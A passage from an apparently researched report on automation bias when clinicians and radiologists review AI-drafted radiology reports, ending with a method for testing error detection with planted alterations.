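The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since one was a clinic and the other a test with no patient waiting. But a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* supports rarity as an explanation. Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared in a visual search task. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials had one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

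Neither experiment used text, and reading a sentence is different from searching an image for a faint shadow. But if misses in routine proofreading rose by the same factor as in mammography, two and a half, the attending physicians in Cologne, who missed 20% of planted errors, would miss half of them in routine work. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a hospital shouldn't assume that ordinary reading catches 80% of errors.

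Readers also overlook things that have nothing to do with their task. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched a scan for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a 5 mm nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not notice it. A surgeon who opens a report to learn whether to operate has no particular reason to look for a wrong word.

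*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., npj Digital Medicine, 2025) describes a simulation that comes closer to everyday reading. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four messages. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug and didn't mention diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

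According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. By these figures, four to eight physicians edited each erroneous draft but left the error in. Editing a text is therefore weak evidence that the editor has checked it. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use.

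The researchers suspect that the good drafts made the physicians less watchful of the bad ones. This is plausible, and automation bias would have the same effect. The simulation can't confirm it because all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, leaving no unaided group for comparison. Howard Forman, a professor of radiology at Yale, raised a similar worry about using GPT-4 as a proofreader. Diagnostic Imaging quotes him asking whether radiologists will still proofread a report as carefully if they know an LLM has already checked it.

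The situation applies to radiology better than the numbers do, because in both settings a doctor with little time reads fluent text that is usually right and has to notice the exception. The misspelled medicine is the error most like an altered descriptor, since it was a single visible word, and at least 13 physicians missed it. In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani, two of the researchers, say that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content. In this study, though, incorrect content was at most slightly easier to catch, since 15 physicians missed the omitted ketoacidosis warning and at least 13 missed each of the other errors.

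The two-thirds miss rate shouldn't be applied to radiology reports. It comes from 20 physicians and four errors, and at least two of those errors tested medical judgement more than attention to wording. The physicians could also compare each draft with the patient's message, which described the symptoms, while someone reading "stable nodule" has no such source to check it against. They also knew that a machine had written the drafts and that they were responsible for correcting them. A referring clinician receives a report signed by a radiologist and may trust it more.

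### What a referring clinician can detect without the images

However carefully clinicians read, they can't detect an altered descriptor from the text alone if nothing in the report contradicts it. In the Massachusetts study of corrected side errors, 32 of the 88 errors appeared in both the findings and the impression. A reader comparing those two sections could have caught at most the other 56, or 64%. A reader who caught 91% of those 56, the Cologne seniors' rate for side confusion, would catch about 58% of all 88 errors.

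Even 58% is probably too high. It combines data from two hospitals and assumes that an error in one section always conflicts with the other, but there is no conflict if the impression doesn't name a side. The 88 errors also include only those that somebody noticed, and people presumably notice errors least when both sections repeat them. The Cologne readers were also radiologists who expected errors. A general practitioner may miss an impossible location, such as a middle lobe in the left lung, that a radiologist would question.

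Unlike a proofreader, a referring clinician knows the patient, which helps when a report names the wrong knee. But a bedside examination does little to distinguish mild from severe narrowing of a carotid artery, so the surgeon needs a second clue in the text, such as the percentage of narrowing, to notice if the wrong word is used.

Certainty is the hardest descriptor to check. If "possible metastasis" becomes "definite metastasis", even the scan may not show which word is correct, because the original word recorded how sure the radiologist was. The clinician would have to ask the radiologist. Rereading the report also won't help when an operation or a change of treatment depends on one descriptor that nothing else in the record confirms. In that case, the useful check is to have a radiologist look at the images again.

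## What radiologists catch when they edit an AI draft beside the images

A radiologist who edits an AI draft has the scan, which a referring clinician usually doesn't. If the draft puts a nodule in the right lung and the image shows it in the left, the radiologist can see the error at a glance. But they have to check each descriptor against the image, and a sentence that reads well doesn't particularly prompt them to do so.

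The quality of signed reports remained good in studies that gave radiologists AI drafts, but accuracy fell steeply when researchers deliberately gave radiologists wrong suggestions. These results can both be true, because an error in one draft out of a hundred barely changes the average quality.

### Trials in which drafts did no measurable harm

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to the question, though it was small. Three readers (one board-certified radiologist and two residents) each reported 20 chest CT scans, editing an AI draft for half of the scans and a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half. The researchers simulated the AI drafts by having GPT-4 insert findings from the original reports into the normal template and, for half of the scans, introduce one to three errors,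 such as an invented or missing finding. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports.

Reports that began as AI drafts averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for reports that began as templates, but the difference was not statistically significant. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 seconds with drafts, although one reader's mean time was slightly longer with drafts.

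Those averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, so a few more errors in the draft group would have reversed the result. The researchers did not report how many planted errors survived into the signed reports. If roughly half of the 30 drafts contained one to three errors, the readers had between 15 and 45 to catch. Subtracting the eight remaining errors doesn't give the detection rate, because some of the eight may have been the readers' own mistakes, and a planted error that survived but seemed minor to the checker would not count.

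The editing screen may have helped readers catch invented findings, because it highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong. An invented pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) stood out, while a missed one looked like normal text. If a draft had the right finding on the wrong side, the highlight would draw attention to the sentence but not to the wrong word. We can't tell from the experiment how readers handle that kind of error, because the researchers describe the planted errors in terms of whole findings that were falsely present or absent.

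Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded. The authors call their study a pilot and ask for a larger trial with real AI drafts and different types and frequencies of error. No larger trial of radiology drafts with planted errors appears to have followed.

Evidence from routine care covers far more reports but includes no planted errors. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) followed radiologists at Northwestern University's 12-hospital health system as they began using an AI model that drafts X-ray reports. They compared 11,980 readings that used a draft with 11,980 earlier readings by the same radiologists. Mean documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Other radiologists rated the clinical accuracy of 800 of these readings, half of which had used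 a draft, without knowing which ones had. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Radiologists later issued addenda correcting errors in 17 reports that had used a draft and 16 that had not.

The Northwestern radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays, but a heavily edited report can still name the wrong side of the body. The study was not randomised, and radiologists had to select the template containing the draft, so they may have used it more often for X-rays suited to it.

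Smaller studies mostly agree that drafts save time and maintain or improve report quality. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two junior radiologists reported on each of 296 patients' chest X-rays, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports written with the draft had an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 without, and took 18.3% less time. A senior radiologist revised the reports before anyone used them for treatment, which gave another chance to catch any remaining errors. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, drafts cut five radiologists' reading times for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and improved their quality scores.

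Forms prefilled by an AI model have given similar results. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) compares free text, an empty structured template and the same template prefilled with the model's predictions. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* reports that in an experiment of this kind, with eight readers and 35 bedside chest X-rays, accuracy was better with the prefilled template. But in another study, covered in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, AI assistance made readers faster without making them more accurate.

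### Why a good average can hide a wrong word

If 1% of drafts contained an altered descriptor that would change care, and radiologists corrected half of them, 0.5% of the signed reports would be dangerously wrong. The 400 draft-assisted readings that the Northwestern raters examined would then include two such reports on average, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of including none. Two low ratings among 400 would hardly change the average score. Across all 11,980 assisted readings, about 60 patients would have a dangerously wrong report.

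Ordinary disagreement between radiologists makes small effects even harder to notice. In the large chest X-ray study that Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed, readers rated 73.3% of the radiologists' reports and 70.5% of the AI reports acceptable. Because radiologists reject more than a quarter of each other's reports, an extra half a percentage point of wrong words won't be noticeable.

The addenda can't be used to count the errors that went unnoticed, because a radiologist writes one only after somebody has noticed an error. The Massachusetts study of wrong-side errors found some that nobody had corrected, so Northwestern may have missed many more errors than the seventeen addenda corrected.

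The total number of errors can also fall while AI drafts introduce new ones. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of more than 20,000 images in which radiologists who drafted reports with Aidoc's First Read platform made significantly fewer major errors. That would be a real benefit. But if the drafts help radiologists catch ten fractures they would have missed and lead them to report one finding on the wrong side, the total falls by nine while one patient receives an error that the radiologist alone would not have made. To detect such errors, a hospital has to count those that came from the drafts separately.

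Some dangerous draft errors are too rare to appear in most trials. At Northwestern, the AI model also ran in the background on 97,651 X-rays as a possible alarm for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Radiologists found 33 unexpected cases that needed a call to the clinical team. For nine of these, the model's report described no significant pneumothorax. That is one such error in about 11,000 X-rays, so only about one would be expected in the 11,980 assisted readings. The radiologists reported all nine, but this doesn't show that they corrected misleading drafts, because only a limited group of them had access to the drafts.

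Better drafts will make such errors rarer still. In *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, Mosaic Clinical Technologies claims that its models' drafts had clinically significant error rates comparable to or lower than those of radiologists' original reports. These are the company's own preliminary results, and they cover drafts before editing. If they hold up, fewer drafts will be wrong, but each wrong one may be harder to notice, as cancers were when they were rare in Evans and colleagues' mammography experiment.

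Which errors get through also depends on who edits the draft. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed the same reports. They made 369 distinct corrections to the AI-written reports, and in 295 cases (80%) only one of the three made the correction. Their corrections to radiologist-written reports overlapped even less. Many of the lone corrections may have been matters of taste. But when a lone correction fixed a real error, the other two radiologists would have signed the report with the error in it, and in most departments only one radiologist edits a draft.

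Vigilance may also change with time. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. The share of drafts they approved without revision rose considerably as they went on. The researchers, led by Eun Kyoung Hong, took this as a sign of growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned, correctly, that most of the drafts were good, but they may also have begun to check less. A few planted errors late in the series would have distinguished between these explanations.

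### How a wrong suggestion changes the reader's answer

Automation bias can work in at least two ways. A radiologist may search the image less because the software has already searched it, or may look at the right spot but defer to the software's finding. Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first value a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. For example, a radiologist who would have measured a nodule at 9 mm might see "6 mm" in the draft, place the measuring marks slightly closer together and settle on 8 mm, which is still wrong even though they checked the image.

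*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* also describes confirmation bias, in which a reader looks mainly for signs that support a diagnosis already in mind. An AI suggestion can supply that diagnosis. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) contrasts this kind of reliance with "calibrated" reliance, in which the clinician forms a view first, treats the AI output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. Sánchez presents the two as opposite ends of a scale, and most clinicians presumably fall between them.

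RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes the best-known experiment on radiologists' tendency to defer to AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

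The 60-point gap among the inexperienced readers overstates how much accuracy they lost to wrong suggestions. It compares mammograms that came with wrong suggestions to others where a right suggestion helped, rather than to mammograms read without AI. The researchers also made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the training set, and a real product with that error rate would probably not last. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies limited by their design, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. Even so, these limits don't easily explain why the experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

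Smaller errors also mislead readers. In a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI system's recommendations by a single category, a change small enough to be plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI recommendation first, they followed the altered one in 65 of 180 readings, or 36.1%. An altered descriptor can go unnoticed in the same way because it is also close to the truth.

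The best evidence on whether readers search less with AI comes from a July 2026 study in *Radiology*. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool failed to mark the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final set. For those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Practice can't explain the fall, because seeing the same cases a second time should have raised their scores.

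Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on those 14 cases, the readers made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the tool (0.44) than without it (0.47). In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), lead author Adnan Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain so many extra misses. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

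The readers did better with false marks than with missing ones. On the 14 cancer-free cases with false marks, their median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. This may not hold beyond this group, which had long experience of mammography and little of AI. Hall lists other limits, including the use of only one vendor's software.

Some evidence suggests that radiologists don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI system than when it came from a human. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the system had lower specificity at the chosen threshold. Still, a radiologist might edit a draft from software more sceptically than one from a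 trusted colleague. In departments where residents already draft reports, radiologists could lose that scepticism if the screen doesn't show which sentences the software wrote.

Experience helps, though none of these studies found that it fully protects readers. In Milan, the least experienced pair of readers followed the altered recommendation in 41.7% of readings and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. LLMs may add another difficulty because they can produce reasons as well as answers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports researchers' argument that expertise lets clinicians tell persuasive but unsound reasoning from a valid explanation.

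A reader can also get the finding right but follow wrong advice about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents assessed breast images alongside LLM risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When they chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to match the estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3% of evaluations. Someone editing a draft could similarly correct "stable" to "enlarging" in the findings but leave "follow-up in one year" in the impression.

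### How a wrong category differs from a wrong word

The mammography experiments can't supply a miss rate for altered descriptors, because the tasks differ in ways that push the rate in both directions.

In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists had to enter a category for every case, so they made a decision each time, however much the suggestion swayed them. A radiologist editing a draft can leave the word "right" in place without deciding anything, and the signed report looks the same whether they checked the word against the scan or never read it. The editor also has many words to check instead of a single category. Both differences suggest that a wrong word would be easier to miss than a wrong category.

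However, good radiologists differ on BI-RADS categories, so deferring to a plausible suggestion can be reasonable. Which lung contains a nodule is normally a matter of fact. If the draft says "right" and the nodule is in the left lung, a radiologist who checks the wording against the image will almost always see the error and has no reason to defer to the software.

Radiologists therefore probably miss errors in different descriptors for different reasons. Severity, margin and certainty are matters of judgement, and the results on wrong categories apply best to them. A radiologist may consider a narrowed artery borderline and let the draft's "mild" stand. With side and negation, the main danger is that the radiologist never compares the draft with the images. With size, the radiologist can easily anchor on the draft's figure, and measuring again takes several clicks. Change over time takes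 the most effort to check, because a radiologist who doesn't simply accept "stable" has to open the earlier scan, find the same nodule and measure it on both scans.

The results on missing marks apply to drafts that miss a finding. A draft that wrongly says "no pneumothorax" resembles a mammogram on which the tool has failed to mark a cancer. Readers were less sensitive in that situation, so radiologists may likewise miss the pneumothorax. But when a draft reports a nodule and gets its size wrong, the text directs the radiologist to the right place. The radiologist may still accept the wrong size, but not because they failed to look for the nodule.

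These are inferences from related experiments. To test them, researchers would need to plant each kind of altered descriptor in drafts and count how many of each kind remain after radiologists edit the drafts.

### How display and reading order affect the error rate

A department can choose what the radiologist sees and when. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested two such choices in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, half of them showing lung cancer, and said each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They saw no AI result in the first session. In the other three, they saw a result that supposedly came from an AI program but that the researchers had chosen. This result was wrongly "normal" for four cancers and wrongly "abnormal" for eight X-rays without cancer.

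In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that they would delete the AI results afterwards. In the other two, they said they would keep the results on file. In one of these two, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal". The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

| Session | No follow-up for a cancer (4 X-rays) | Follow-up without cancer (8 X-rays) |
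|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The increase from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0% is the firmest result, because the same radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the wrong advice. It supports Dratsch's finding and avoids the weakness of comparing different cases.

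The differences between the three AI sessions are much less certain. The researchers analysed results from five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who did not fully believe the cover story, so each figure for missed cancers is based on 20 readings. The apparent benefit of the box, a drop from 33.0% to 20.7%, amounts to two or three readings. The session with the box always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time. None of the four missed cancers had a box, because the AI result for them was "normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays and left the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones, but practice could explain the result just as well.

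Keeping the results on file raised unnecessary follow-up from 80.5% to 86.0%, a statistically significant difference, but did not significantly affect missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI result when there will be a record of the disagreement. Deleting AI drafts would be a poor response, because a department needs them to find out which errors its radiologists correct and which they leave. It could instead tell radiologists that it expects disagreement and finds corrections useful, though Bernstein and colleagues did not test this approach. A later section covers the legal consequences of storing drafts.

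Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI output, gave a larger improvement in Milan. When readers saw them beside the AI recommendation, they followed 17.8% of the altered recommendations, down from 36.1% without them. The rate for the two least experienced readers fell from 41.7% (25 of 60 readings) to 20.0% (12 of 60). Even the two most experienced readers still followed about one altered recommendation in six.

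The Milan experiment has the same weakness as Bernstein's. Readers examined each case unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart, so they had already seen each case twice before they saw the heatmaps. In another study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and adding explanations brought it to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

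A heatmap could reveal some wrong words but not others. If a draft has "left" and the coloured patch lies over the right lung, the radiologist can see the conflict. But a patch over a nodule doesn't show whether the nodule has grown. For checking "stable", it would be more useful to show the old and new images side by side with both measurements.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found mixed evidence for highlighting methods and more consistent benefits from displays that make readers compare alternatives. In one small experiment, 10 participants saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI. In another, 16 participants saw similar past cases, which also improved accuracy. A drafting system could similarly offer "stable" and "enlarging" together, each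 with its supporting measurements, so that the radiologist has to choose one. This would be slower than accepting a finished sentence, and the delay is partly intentional.

Reading the images before seeing the draft gives radiologists an opinion of their own, but the Milan results suggest that this does little to prevent anchoring. For half of the altered recommendations, the readers gave their own answer before they saw the AI output. They then changed a correct answer to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), barely fewer than the 65 errors when the AI output came first. The researchers call this anchoring-related revision bias, although the readers were abandoning their own first answer. The two counts measure slightly different things, because some of the 65 errors might have happened without any AI, whereas in the other 61 readings the reader had been right until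 they saw the recommendation.

If radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI draft, a department can later check what changed, which it can't do when they start from the draft. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and then examining the changes from correct to incorrect as well as the helpful corrections. A department that did this with reports could see when a radiologist had dictated "9 mm" and signed "6 mm", and it would be sensible to ask why. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents read mammograms before seeing the AI output. When they then changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

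Reading the full scan before seeing the draft would use up much of the time that drafts save, and saving time is the main reason to buy the software. Radiologists could instead enter only a few descriptors first, such as the side, the largest measurement and the change since the last scan, and software could flag any conflict with the draft. Altering these descriptors does some of the most harm, and entering them takes seconds once the radiologist has looked at the scan. This compromise is untested. It might also help radiologists in court, since mock jurors in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI result.

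A department can also avoid automation bias in the original reading by running the AI system only after the radiologist has signed the report, though this saves no drafting time. ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a commercial system that checked 25,104 chest X-rays in this way at two institutions and helped to identify clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1% of them, or about 25. Because the system looks for findings that the report lacks, it could miss an error in the size of a nodule that the report mentions.

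The easiest measure is to tell radiologists that drafts may be wrong. RSNA's *Alarming New Study* (2026) describes an experiment with fake X-rays that suggests how much a warning can help. Researchers asked 17 radiologists to rate the technical quality of a set of images and then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. After being told that the set contained fakes, the radiologists classified 75% of the images correctly on average. The two figures measure different things, and guessing would have given about 50% on the second task, so the warning helped but left many errors. It also came just before a test in which half of the images were fake. A permanent notice above every draft would probably help less, because nearly all of those drafts would have nothing seriously wrong.

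## Testing detection in a department with planted alterations

No published experiment appears to have measured how often radiologists leave an altered descriptor in an AI draft, so a department that wants to know has to plant alterations and test its own radiologists. A careless test can make them look much more reliable than they are in ordinary work.

### Choosing and writing the alterations

The tester starts with the alterations that would do the most harm. In the ranking suggested earlier, these are a wrong side before an operation and a reversed emergency finding, followed by altered wording about severity and change over time. A test of 60 alterations might include 15 of each kind. The groups don't have to be equal, but the tester should fix their sizes beforehand because the overall score depends on the mix.

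*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for planting errors, which a department can adapt. The study used GPT-4.1 to plant errors in order to test LLM judges, which grade a report by comparing it with a reference report. Each error had to change the meaning, so replacing "normal" with "unremarkable" didn't count. It also had to suit the type of scan and the body part, and be serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The model could put only one error in a sentence and had to keep the report's formatting. For each change, it recorded the sentence's position, the original and new wording, and a short explanation.

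In a separate step, GPT-4.1 checked whether each change was plausible. It rejected findings that were outside the scanned part of the body, that the type of scan couldn't show, or that contradicted the rest of the report in an unrealistic way. After a rejection, the model tried again, up to five times, and the researchers dropped any report that still failed. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible, so the automatic check doesn't replace a human one.

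Bologna and colleagues planted only invented findings and omissions, with up to three in a report. A test of altered descriptors should include only one per report, because a radiologist who finds one error will probably read the rest of the draft more suspiciously. The researchers left the fields for severity and potential harm in their log format empty, but a department should fill them in.

The tester should also note whether each alteration could be detected from another part of the report, from another record or only from the images. A good test includes some alterations that leave a contradiction in the text and some that don't, since both occur in practice. Changing the side in both the findings and the impression counts as one alteration because only one fact has changed.

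Two radiologists who won't be readers in the test should then each examine every case and its images independently. They should check that the original word is right, because the AI draft may already contain an error that the tester would correct by accident. They should also check that the new word is wrong and would change the patient's care. Bologna and colleagues' automatic check tested whether alterations were plausible, but not whether they were important, and the radiologists in Corbière and colleagues' experiment judged most of the errors they logged to be insignificant. The tester should drop any alteration on which the two radiologists disagree, so it may take 90 candidates to get 60 usable alterations.

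### Running the test

The tester mixes the altered drafts with unaltered ones in random order. Neither the readers nor the person running the sessions should know which drafts are altered. Ideally, each case is altered for one reader and unaltered for another, so the tester can also see how often readers change the same word when it is correct.

The series should open with a run of unaltered drafts, because radiologists who have used a drafting tool for months will have come to trust it. Dratsch's mammography experiment similarly opened with correct suggestions. The radiologists being tested also need the same screen, access to earlier scans and time pressure as in their normal work.

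When a reader is ready to sign, the software saves the text and the tester compares it with the log. Some results will be unclear. For example, a reader may correct "left" in the findings but leave it in the impression, or delete the whole sentence and the finding with it. The safest rule is to count an alteration as caught only if the report gives the correct fact everywhere it matters. The tester should write this rule down before the first session and report partial corrections separately.

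Finally, the tester has to remove every planted error before it can reach a patient's record. The tester can do this with archived cases by keeping the test copies outside the clinical system, but it is much harder in live work.

### Archived cases or live work

An archived test uses old scans of patients whose care no longer depends on the reading. Later scans or biopsies may confirm which word was correct. The readers agree to take part, and an ethics board may need to approve the use of the records. Patients face almost no risk, but the readers know they are being tested and that nobody is waiting for the result.

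Evans and colleagues made the test more realistic without altering a current patient's report. They inserted archived mammograms into the hospital's real worklist under fictitious names, dates of birth and identification numbers, and kept the resulting reports out of the official record. All 14 radiologists had given written consent, and the hospital's review board had approved the study. Radiologists learned that a case had been inserted only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. None reported recognising an inserted case before then.

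A department could insert archived scans with altered AI drafts in the same way. Evans and colleagues found the method hard to arrange but thought it could become part of routine quality checks. It suited their service because radiologists read the mammograms in batches, hours or days after the examination. It would work poorly in an emergency department, because a radiologist who finds a brain bleed in an invented patient will try to phone the patient's doctor, and searching for that doctor takes time away from real patients.

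Altering a current patient's draft would be the most realistic test and also the most dangerous. The planted word could reach other staff before the report is signed, for example if the radiologist reads it out over the phone or the ward can see a preliminary version. The software would have to hide the draft from everyone else and block its release until the original word was restored. It would also have to show the radiologist the corrected sentence for approval, because otherwise they would have signed a text they had not read, but this would reveal the test. The planted error could also distract the radiologist from something else on the scan.

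These risks are hard to justify when a department can answer nearly the same question with inserted cases, so it should not alter current patients' drafts. It should start with a test on archived cases, which will expose badly written alterations, and then insert archived cases into live work if its workflow allows.

### What rare errors do to detection

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. It also occurs outside mammography. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites earlier studies that found it for blood clots in the lungs and for wrist fractures. Rarity could make readers worse at telling a target from a harmless feature, or make them demand more evidence before reporting a target.

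The evidence favours the second explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's decision threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, which made them much more likely to answer "nothing there". Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when studies that find small shifts go unpublished.

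None of these studies tested reading text. If the effect carries over, a radiologist who almost never finds an error in a draft will need stronger evidence before changing a word. This would probably matter more for borderline severity words than for a nodule reported in the wrong lung, where the evidence is plain. Planting errors in half of the drafts would lower the amount of evidence radiologists need before making a change, so the test would overstate how well the department's radiologists normally detect errors.

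Airports have long tested security officers with rare planted targets. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. The planted threats are also meant to improve detection. The US Transportation Security Administration says on its page *Threat Image Projection* that they keep officers "focused and attentive".

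Experiments suggest that planting targets can make people better at finding the other targets, which complicates using planted ones to measure detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T was present in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each one, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Planting errors in reports may likewise make radiologists more careful during the test.

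But the improvement was narrow. In a second experiment, participants looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that the extra trials drew attention to shapes resembling the more frequent target, but didn't make participants inspect more items. If the same holds for reports, planting mostly left-right swaps could teach radiologists to check the side but do little to help them notice changes involving the word "stable".

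Planted targets do not always help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them into simulated breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms.

Telling radiologists after every draft whether they were right could distort the result in the other direction. Caruso and colleagues found a larger threshold shift in studies that gave feedback after every trial, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. The tester should therefore wait until the end of a round to give the results.

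Reading time is the main obstacle to keeping errors rare. Suppose editing a draft takes three minutes. If 1% of drafts have a planted alteration, a test with 60 alterations needs 6,000 drafts, or 300 hours of reading. No department will spend that long on an archived test. At 10%, the test needs 600 drafts and 30 hours, or five hours for each of six readers, but the readers will see errors far more often than they should in practice.

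Running the test during live work solves this problem because radiologists are already reading the other drafts. A department that reports 200 drafts a day could insert two altered ones a day and reach 60 in 30 working days. With another 60 unaltered inserts for comparison, the test would add about six hours of reading in total.

### How many alterations are enough

The calculations below are also illustrative. Suppose that radiologists catch 45 of 60 planted alterations, a detection rate of 75%. Another 60 alterations of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate, and a 95% Wilson interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the result. For a proportion *p* based on *n* alterations, its limits are

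(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. Here the interval runs from about 63% to 84%, so the radiologists could be missing as few as 16% of such alterations or as many as 37%.

Radiologists who miss about one alteration in 20 could still catch all 60 alterations planted in a test. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of missing none of the 60 is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰, which is 5% when *m* is 4.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the radiologists would have to catch about 300 alterations without missing any.

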